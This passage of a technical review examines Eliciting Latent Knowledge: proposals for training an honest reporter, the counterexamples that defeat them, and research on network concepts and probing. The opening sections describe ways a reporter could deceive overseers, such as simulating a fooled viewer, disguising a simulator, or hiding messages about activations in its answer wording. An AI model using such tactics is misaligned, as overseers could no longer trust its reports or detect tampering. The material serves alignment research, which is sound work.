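Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, because the human simulator's answers can't change while the footage stays the same. A reporter can pass this test without becoming any more accurate by using the predictor's activations as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the footage.

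Others tried to recognise the simulator by its contents. A reporter that simulates people must contain a model of people, so trainers could penalise any reporter that is easy to convert into a predictor of human behaviour. But training might then produce a disguised simulator. Many researchers think it is possible to scramble a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing about how it works. A scrambled simulator would give the same answers and be useless for any other purpose. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. If simulating a person is far easier than translating, it will still be easier when the simulator also has to be disguised.

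The largest group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Honest answers about what is behind the screen should help it much more than random ones, since working backwards from the roll to the dice can be very hard. However, the reporter can hide a message in its wording. If it can phrase each of 100 answers in two ways, it can send the second AI 100 bits about the activations while telling the humans whatever a viewer would believe.

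These three counterexamples work whenever human simulation takes much less computation than translation, and they require no new assumption about the world. ARC gave at most an honourable mention to proposals they defeat. The proposals that won prizes fail only under further conditions.

For example, some entrants tried to block hidden messages by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that the answers were consistent with one another. The reporter must then hide its message in its choice of a whole story about the world. It could use facts that don't affect anything on camera, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Even if trainers ask only about the vault, the footage leaves many details open, including whether any tampering took place. But this assumes that the reporter can efficiently encode a message in a consistent story, which may not be possible. ARC called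 this a substantive extra assumption.

Sam Marks's winning entry required the reporter to be continuous, so trainers could penalise it if its answers changed a lot when the predictor's activations changed only a little. For example, a thief might try to raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The translator's answers for the ninth and tenth attempts are much the same, while the simulator's switch from "stolen" to "safe". This approach fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes, so an honest translator's answers would also have to change abruptly.

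A third approach was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to work out what a viewer would see. The counterexample is a very efficient compression that simulates a person, works out which situations that person would consider possible, and records only which of them to report. This drops everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, but it also copies their mistakes. A naive version would have to list every possible world, so the counterexample depends on an approximation that takes far less computation. ARC counted the existence of such an approximation as another pessimistic assumption, and expected the best practical compression to mix translation with simulation.

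Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. Trainers pick a question and a different answer, say "the diamond is gone". They find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer, recompute everything that depends on the change, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter can use one part of the state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a viewer. When the signal is changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of an imagined situation and gives the answers a person would give about that situation. Changing the signal is a smaller change than realistically altering the facts, so the search selects it, and all the answers make sense. If each fact had a fixed location in the predictor, the trainers could prevent this by restricting the reporter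 to that location. The counterexample assumes that facts have no fixed locations. The predictor might, for instance, add them to a list as it discovers them.

Several entrants suggested growing the predictor in small steps and updating the reporter at each step. The first predictor would be simple enough that training would favor the direct translator, and updating the translator slightly should then take a smaller change than switching to a human simulator. ARC connects this with a common view among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest. The breaker responds with a predictor that develops a second, very different way of representing the world, as if it had tracked gliders in the Game of Life and then began tracking cells as well. The translator needs a new dictionary for the second representation, and adding a human simulator may be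 simpler. This assumes that the predictor doesn't learn its own mapping between the two representations, which the translator could otherwise use.

These extra conditions matter to anyone who would accept a method that usually works. A proposal that fails only when the predictor has no stable layout is more likely to work on a real network than one that fails whenever simulation takes little compute.

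### Describing a better evaluator

Other entrants wanted to train on judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, *H*(1) to *H*(*N*), hoping that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to imitate a slightly better evaluator, *H*(*M*), who can still be deceived. Trainers can discourage this by tagging each label with its evaluator's number, since the reporter then has to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes. But the reporter may then learn how people produce the labels for each tag, and behave badly when given a tag that no real evaluator could have produced.

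Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They attached a description of the evaluator to every training example, and after training they described a better evaluator than any the model had seen. They compared this with training on the same examples without descriptions, and with the descriptions shuffled to check whether the extra text had an effect of its own.

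In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on slanted responses to political prompts. Another model had written each response from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the description stated that viewpoint. At test time, the description was "UNBIASED". An automated grader judged how evenly the trained model treated the two sides in 1,350 new pairs of prompts.

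In the second experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of *s* for accepting one, where *s* represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. In training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the description at test time corresponded to 0.

| Training | Even-handedness | False positives (accepting a wrong sum) | Accuracy on sums |
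|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions helped in both experiments, though not reliably in the second. In the first, they undid a little under half of the damage from the slanted training. Harris and colleagues treat this political result as only a rough indication, because the grader belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training responses. In the second experiment, six of nine training runs produced models that responded strongly to the description, while the other three kept agreeing with users.

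Both tests are easier than ELK. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative viewpoints, so the model had examples on either side of it. In the sums test, telling the truth was already rewarded more than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1, and the test description continued that pattern. A perfect evaluator of one-digit sums also always gets the right answer. In the SmartVault, a model that tries to satisfy an ideal evaluator might report what it knows or work out what an ideal viewer would conclude from the footage, and these experiments can't show which it would do.

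Models can outperform their teachers. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), work from 2023 showed that a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model can close a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Proposed explanations include the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization, and stopping the training before the student learns the teacher's errors. Harris and colleagues point out that the student avoids only some of these errors, and they expect it to learn the systematic ones that a simple rule can reproduce. A viewer's errors about undetectable tampering are systematic in this way, since the viewer always believes the footage.

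Another option is to train without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on labels it had produced itself, chosen so that the model judged them all to reflect a single concept. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with them, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

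*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used models to check one another through peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers. The experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. Training with this reward recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost when trained on deception. The method has a weakness for ELK, because models that all simulate the same viewer would also predict one another well.

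In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are. In those datasets, no other feature stands out more than truth, the training examples are balanced, and the model can give every question a well-defined answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties, and tested both methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods recovered only part of the lost performance. The first challenge is the closest to ELK, since what people believe may well stand out more in a language model than what is true.

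## How close are networks' concepts to human ones?

Most of the counterexamples to these penalties assume that translating is more complex than imitating a person. Whether that is true of a real network depends on how closely its concepts match ours, since a closer match allows a simpler translation. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding this match. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or network uses to represent the world.

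Christiano and colleagues describe several ways the predictor's ontology could differ from ours. For example, its concepts might be lower-level, like the cells in the Game of Life or the atoms that make up solid objects. They find this picture useful but don't think it very likely in practice.

The predictor's concepts might also be higher-level. An AI could make long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Somebody could in theory translate those principles into claims about individuals. But the AI would also be good at predicting what individuals say, so training might produce the human simulator instead.

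Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's internals don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. Their example is large language models, in which researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. They thought it possible that these models mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, but also that some of the computation has no short explanation and that this will get worse as models become more capable than people.

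Early evidence from small language models showed a milder difference. *Asking without Telling* (2020) made a classifier sort the activations of BERT and ELMo into subclasses that nobody had labelled. Some matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others went beyond the standard labels, for instance by separating large numbers from small ones, a distinction that people also make.

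### Concepts as directions

The most optimistic view of a network's concepts is the linear representation hypothesis. The activations at one stage of a network are a list of *D* numbers, which we can treat as a point *h* in a *D*-dimensional space. As *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the hypothesis, each high-level property corresponds, at least approximately, to a single direction *d*, and the projection

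*h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_D d_D*

consistently rises as the property becomes more present in the input. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a causal version, in which moving the activations along *d* makes the property more likely in the output without affecting causally unrelated properties. The first version says that an observer can read the concept, and the second that the network's output depends on it. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), there is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. (Stretching the space along one axis, for example, leaves every concept readable but changes the angles between them.)

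If the hypothesis holds, translators are small. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a direction takes 4,096 numbers, and a yes-or-no answer needs one more for the threshold. At 16 bits per number, that is about 8 kilobytes. A dictionary of 1,000 concepts would have about 4.1 million numbers, equal to 0.05% of the weights in a network with 8 billion. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the weights in each layer but only doubles the length of a direction, so the dictionary shrinks relative to the network. The dictionary would still outgrow a human simulator of fixed size, but only in an extremely wide network.

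Substantial evidence supports the hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments that found linear representations of where places are and when events happened, as well as a direction for truth, which needs separate discussion. It also reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, these linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none, which would mean that linearity is not an accident of one training run. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation. It assumes that hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both a passage of text and the next word, and proves that a model trained to predict the next word represents those concepts linearly, whatever its architecture. But the proof assumes that such concepts generate the data, which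 is a large part of what we would want to establish about a predictor.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) mentions work on features that are not one-dimensional. In the best-known example, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another, and use these circles for calendar arithmetic. If day *k* sits at an angle of 2π*k*/7, no single direction can represent the order of the week, because the projection onto any direction rises for part of the week and falls for the rest.

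However, the circle adds little to the size of the translator. Reading the day from it takes two directions instead of one, or 8,192 numbers, plus a few more to locate the centre. One direction, from the centre towards Monday, is still enough to answer "is it Monday?", because Monday's point lies further along it than any other day's.

Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that are almost at right angles, so reading one feature picks up slight traces of others. A more serious limitation is that researchers have mostly looked for concepts they can label, using methods that can find only directions. These methods would miss the messy concepts that Christiano and colleagues fear, so finding many directions doesn't show that networks have few concepts of other kinds.

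### When one model's concepts determine another's

There is also a theoretical argument that very different minds should share some concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable of their own, called a latent. Wentworth and Lorell require each latent *Λ* to account for everything that connects the two parts, a condition they call mediation:

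*P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*

In other words, someone who already knows *Λ* learns nothing more about *X₂* by looking at *X₁*.

Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has one exactly when her latent also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that she can work it out from either part alone:

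*Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two well-separated regions, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by measuring those in the other.

Redundancy is enough because Bob's latent accounts for everything *X₁* and *X₂* have in common. Each part reveals Alice's latent, so it is one of those things, and Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use *X₁* itself as his latent, which is clumsy but meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X₁*. He could equally use *X₂*, so hers must be a function of that too.

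We can apply the theorem with the human in Alice's place and the predictor in Bob's. If a human concept is a natural latent, any predictor that meets the conditions contains enough information to recover it, even if the predictor represents only atoms. This supports the intuition of Christiano and colleagues that a faithful translation exists. But the theorem doesn't limit how long or slow the translation is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents also have to work out which words refer to which latents.

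Natural latents do not always exist, and the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose that Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation by *ε_med* bits, and that either part of the world leaves at most *ε_red* bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The theorem then becomes

*H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red*

so Bob's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's on average.

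Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and seeing the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority Carol noted. The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

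When the conditions hold only approximately, we lose the guarantee about any particular case. A translation with an average uncertainty of 0.12 bits could be certain 88% of the time and a 50/50 guess the other 12%. In Carol's example, most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. In the SmartVault, it might come from the rare plans that involve tampering, and we couldn't tell this from a low average error.

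It is also unclear what the observable parts should be in ELK. If they are two stretches of camera footage, undetectable tampering violates redundancy, because neither stretch reveals whether the diamond is there. If they are physical parts of the room, the diamond's location might qualify as a natural latent. However, the theorem would then require the person and the predictor to make the same predictions about those parts of the room, and the predictor has only learned to predict footage.

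### Do networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds in practice share most of their concepts. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. As evidence about networks, they cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text.

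Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. They ran the images through a vision network and the captions through a language model. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network's activation space and counted how many were the same. The overlap would be about 1% by chance, and it increased with the language model's ability.

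*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the test on 204 pairs of networks. Some measures of similarity give wider networks higher scores even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and measuring how high the scores got by chance. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure, which compares the similarities among all items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

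*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) argues that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two networks may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the vision network might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car. When the researchers searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap for one pair of networks fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap stayed stable when they let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection. They also found that agreement improves with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

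Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection compares the networks at a finer scale, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. The correction for choosing the best layers can also remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and global similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, but the correlation stayed positive when they compared fixed layers. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

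*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) used another global measure, the tree of shortest total length that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the connections two networks share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure largely repeats the neighbour test.

For ELK, it matters a great deal how fine-grained the agreement is. A vault with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera are close together in any coarse classification, so two networks could classify both as vaults without sharing a concept that distinguishes one from the other.

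### Translating without a dictionary

A more demanding test is to translate between networks without examples of correct translations. This is close to Blind Translation, the problem of matching words to a predictor's internals when nothing signals a mistake. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text embeddings without such examples. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and different embedding models give the same text completely different numbers.

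The vec2vec method learns from a million embeddings from each of two models, with the two sets computed from different texts. A translator network maps embeddings from either model into a shared space, and from there into either model's space. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. This alone would not preserve meaning, because a translated embedding could look real but match a different text. Training therefore also penalises the translator if an embedding changes when translated into the other model's space and back, or if translation changes the relationships between embeddings.

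To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates. They trained on text from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers, then also tested on tweets and medical records:

| Translation | Wikipedia text | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
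| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because GTE's embeddings already match Stella's perfectly on Wikipedia text without any translation. In the other rows, untranslated embeddings almost never match, so the Wikipedia results there show that two networks can share enough structure for a translator to find the correspondence by itself. But training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several attempts.

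Such a translator may be simple. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces using linear transformations, and a linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces takes only 589,824 numbers.

This is encouraging for ELK, but the models had much in common. Jha and colleagues conjecture convergence only for networks with the same objective and the same kind of data, and a person and a predictor share neither. Jha and colleagues could also measure the errors on medical records because they had the correct embeddings. Overseers who train a translator on ordinary plans and use it on plans with hidden tampering could not check its errors this way.

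### Networks that learn from people, and one that didn't

Agreement among today's networks may be weak evidence about superhuman ones. Networks trained on human writing and photographs could agree because of what people chose to describe and photograph, rather than because the world has only one good description. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from such agreement, since some of it may reflect spurious correlations.

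*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found their representations most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were more similar than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on a global measure). The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. If that is right, convergence among models that learn from people is no reason to expect models to keep converging beyond human ability.

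AlphaZero is a better test because it became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers first checked whether their method could find human concepts. For each concept, they searched for a direction in the network's activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. In one late layer, this ordering held on new positions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles, and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Pushing the activations along the direction for a strategic theme could also improve AlphaZero's moves on puzzles about that theme, so the network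 could use the information.

To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. They looked for a direction along which the continuation it preferred scored higher than those it rejected, or consistently lower if the plan was to avoid something. Some of the many candidates they found were familiar ideas, and others were patterns that applied to only one position.

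They kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on examples of the concept and compared its progress with that of a student trained on other positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games.

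Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Total puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
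| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. With the puzzles divided equally among the three phases, the scores correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they studied AlphaZero's solutions and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters might have learned something general about its style, or the later puzzles might have been easier.

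The grandmasters' comments suggest that at least some of the learning was real. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one example, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that would weaken Black's position, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square, but after seeing the solution, explained why provoking the pawn advance was better. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept, which involved favouring space over material, did not seem to work.

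AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet linear probes found many human chess concepts in it. For ELK, this may matter more than the new concepts found in AlphaZero, because a reporter doesn't have to explain new science. The new concepts are also limited evidence of how common alien concepts are, because the method used to find them could detect only linear concepts and kept only those that another network could learn.

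A network's concepts are also easier to match to human ones in chess than they would be in the SmartVault. AlphaZero receives the positions of the pieces as input, so it starts with the same basic objects as a human player. A predictor that starts from camera footage has to form its own concept of a diamond.

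## How can what a probe learned be told apart from what the network encodes?

When a probe predicts a property accurately, the network may have computed the property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how hard it is to tell which. They studied ELMo, an early language model that computes 1,024 numbers for each word at each of its two main layers. Their probe used the first layer's numbers to choose one of 45 grammatical tags for the word, such as plural noun or adjective. With a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the probe chose the right tag 97.3% of the time.

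ELMo may compute each word's part of speech, with the probe only reading the result. Or the activations may do little more than identify the word, and the probe, which has about a million weights, may have memorised the tags that words usually take. Memorising is enough to tag most words correctly. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing* that looking words up in a table built from the training labels gave the right tag for 86% of English words.

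### Labels that mean nothing

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to train the same kind of probe on a control task, whose labels have nothing to do with grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in real text, and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adjectives, it was an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

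*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. The linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, does nearly as well on the real tags and memorises much less, though it still gets 71.2% of arbitrary tags right. Cutting the large probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

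The probes also made different mistakes. The large one often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear one rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them itself.

Pimentel and colleagues, who proved that activations contain no information beyond what is in the input, objected that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. So the control can detect a probe that memorises words, but not one that has itself learned some grammar.

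*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its own prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A random tag depends on which word it belongs to, and activations encode the word's identity, so the control score partly reflects the activations. Hewitt and Liang had noticed a related effect in ELMo, where a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

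Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did, and takes a high value to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. Some newer controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's chain of thought will work when transplanted into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis were selective relative to the second control. They scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B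 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A control of this kind rules out only the shortcut that somebody thought to build into it.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe's accuracy takes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations *h*, but only Alice has the labels *y*, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With *K* possible labels and no probe, each label costs log₂ *K* bits. With a probe, a label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to send that too, and the total codelength is

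*L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)*

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 1,000 bits without a probe. One probe learns a real property and another learns random labels. Both are right 95% of the time, and both always give their answer a probability of 0.95. A right answer then costs 0.07 bits and a wrong one 4.3 bits, so the labels take about 286 bits in either case. If the first probe takes 100 bits to describe and the second 600, because it stores many separate facts, the totals are very different. (The sizes of the probes are invented.)

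| Labels | Cost of labels | Cost of probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real property | 286 bits | 100 bits | 386 bits |
| Random | 286 bits | 600 bits | 886 bits |

Voita and Titov used two methods to measure how many bits it takes to describe a real probe. One, the variational code, starts from a probability distribution *α* over the probe's weights, which Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. Training finds a second distribution *β*, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others. Describing the probe then takes KL(*β* ‖ *α*) bits, a standard measure of how far *β* differs from *α*. Weights that can vary without spoiling the predictions add few bits.

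The online code avoids sending the probe at all. Alice sends a first block of labels without one, and then she and Bob each train the same probe on that block. She uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the first block has *t₁* labels and *θᵢ* is the probe after *i* blocks, the codelength is

*L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1)*

Suppose the first block of the 1,000 labels above has 100 labels and takes 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on that block can encode the other 900 at 0.3 bits each, the total is 370 bits. With random labels, training on the first 100 might not help with the next 400, which would then take 400 bits. If the probe has by then seen enough words to encode the last 500 at 0.6 bits each, the total is 800 bits. These figures are also invented, but they show why a property that a probe can learn from a few examples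 gets a short code.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on 950,028 training words, using a probe with two hidden layers. Without a probe, the tags would take about 5.2 million bits. The variational codelengths were far shorter:

| Part of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
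| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

ELMo starts from word embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Using these embeddings, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took a much longer code. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while codelength ranked them correctly for all ten. The online code gave similar results. The variational method also removes units a probe doesn't need. For probes on ELMo's first layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

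Codelength still depends on the choice of the distribution *α*. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that a researcher can always choose an *α* that gives a favoured kind of probe a short codelength. The online code doesn't need *α*, but it depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure. Either way, the result depends on the researcher's choices about the probe, as it does with usable information.

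### Should a probe be simple?

All this favours simple probes, and many researchers argued for them directly. A linear probe can't compute much by itself, so if it succeeds, the information must be in a form that is easy to use. Alain and Bengio, who used linear probes to study image classifiers, had reason to expect this because a classifier's last layer is linear, so the earlier layers have to produce information in a form that a linear layer can use.

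However, that reason applies best to the last layer. Activations in the middle of a network go through more nonlinear layers, and training doesn't require them to be linearly readable. Saphra and Lopez therefore objected in 2019 that a simple probe may miss structure the network has. Pimentel and colleagues used complex probes for a different reason. They wanted the best estimate of all the information present.

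Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of such missed structure when they trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. After they adjusted the probes for selectivity, the best nonlinear one reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a simple bilinear one (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words). They concluded that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe can't extract. But the nonlinear probe's selectivity was only 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear one, so its extra correct answers may reflect what the probe learned rather than what ELMo encodes.

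Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues proposed to stop looking for the right level of complexity and plot accuracy against all of them. They train many probes on the same activations and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form a curve called the Pareto frontier. For linear probes with weight matrix *W*, they trace it by minimising

*−Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*_∗

for different values of *λ*. The nuclear norm ‖*W*‖_∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. For nonlinear probes, they measured complexity by how well a probe could memorise its training data after they shuffled the labels.

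The curves showed that a preference for simple probes can mislead too. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues compared BERT's activations with a baseline that contained only the identity of each word. For part-of-speech tags in English, the baseline gave better results than BERT when the probes were very simple. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, it did better at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. They call it nonsensical to conclude from this that a word's identity contains more grammar than BERT's activations for the whole sentence. The task is so close to looking up words that the contextual information in BERT's activations hardly matters.

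The researchers got more sensible results when they asked for the full grammatical structure of a sentence. They summarised each curve by the area under it, but warned against reporting the area alone. In English, the area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, which ignores context. In Marathi, fastText was still slightly ahead, at 0.27 to BERT's 0.25.

For ELK, researchers could draw one curve for probes on the activations and another for probes on the predictor's raw input, which would extend the no-access baseline to every level of probe complexity. This comparison doesn't require the network to encode information linearly. Researchers could also limit the probe to what the network's remaining layers can compute, which is less arbitrary than requiring linearity. But in a large network, the layers after an early one can compute a great deal, so this would hardly limit a probe near the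 input.

### Networks with random weights

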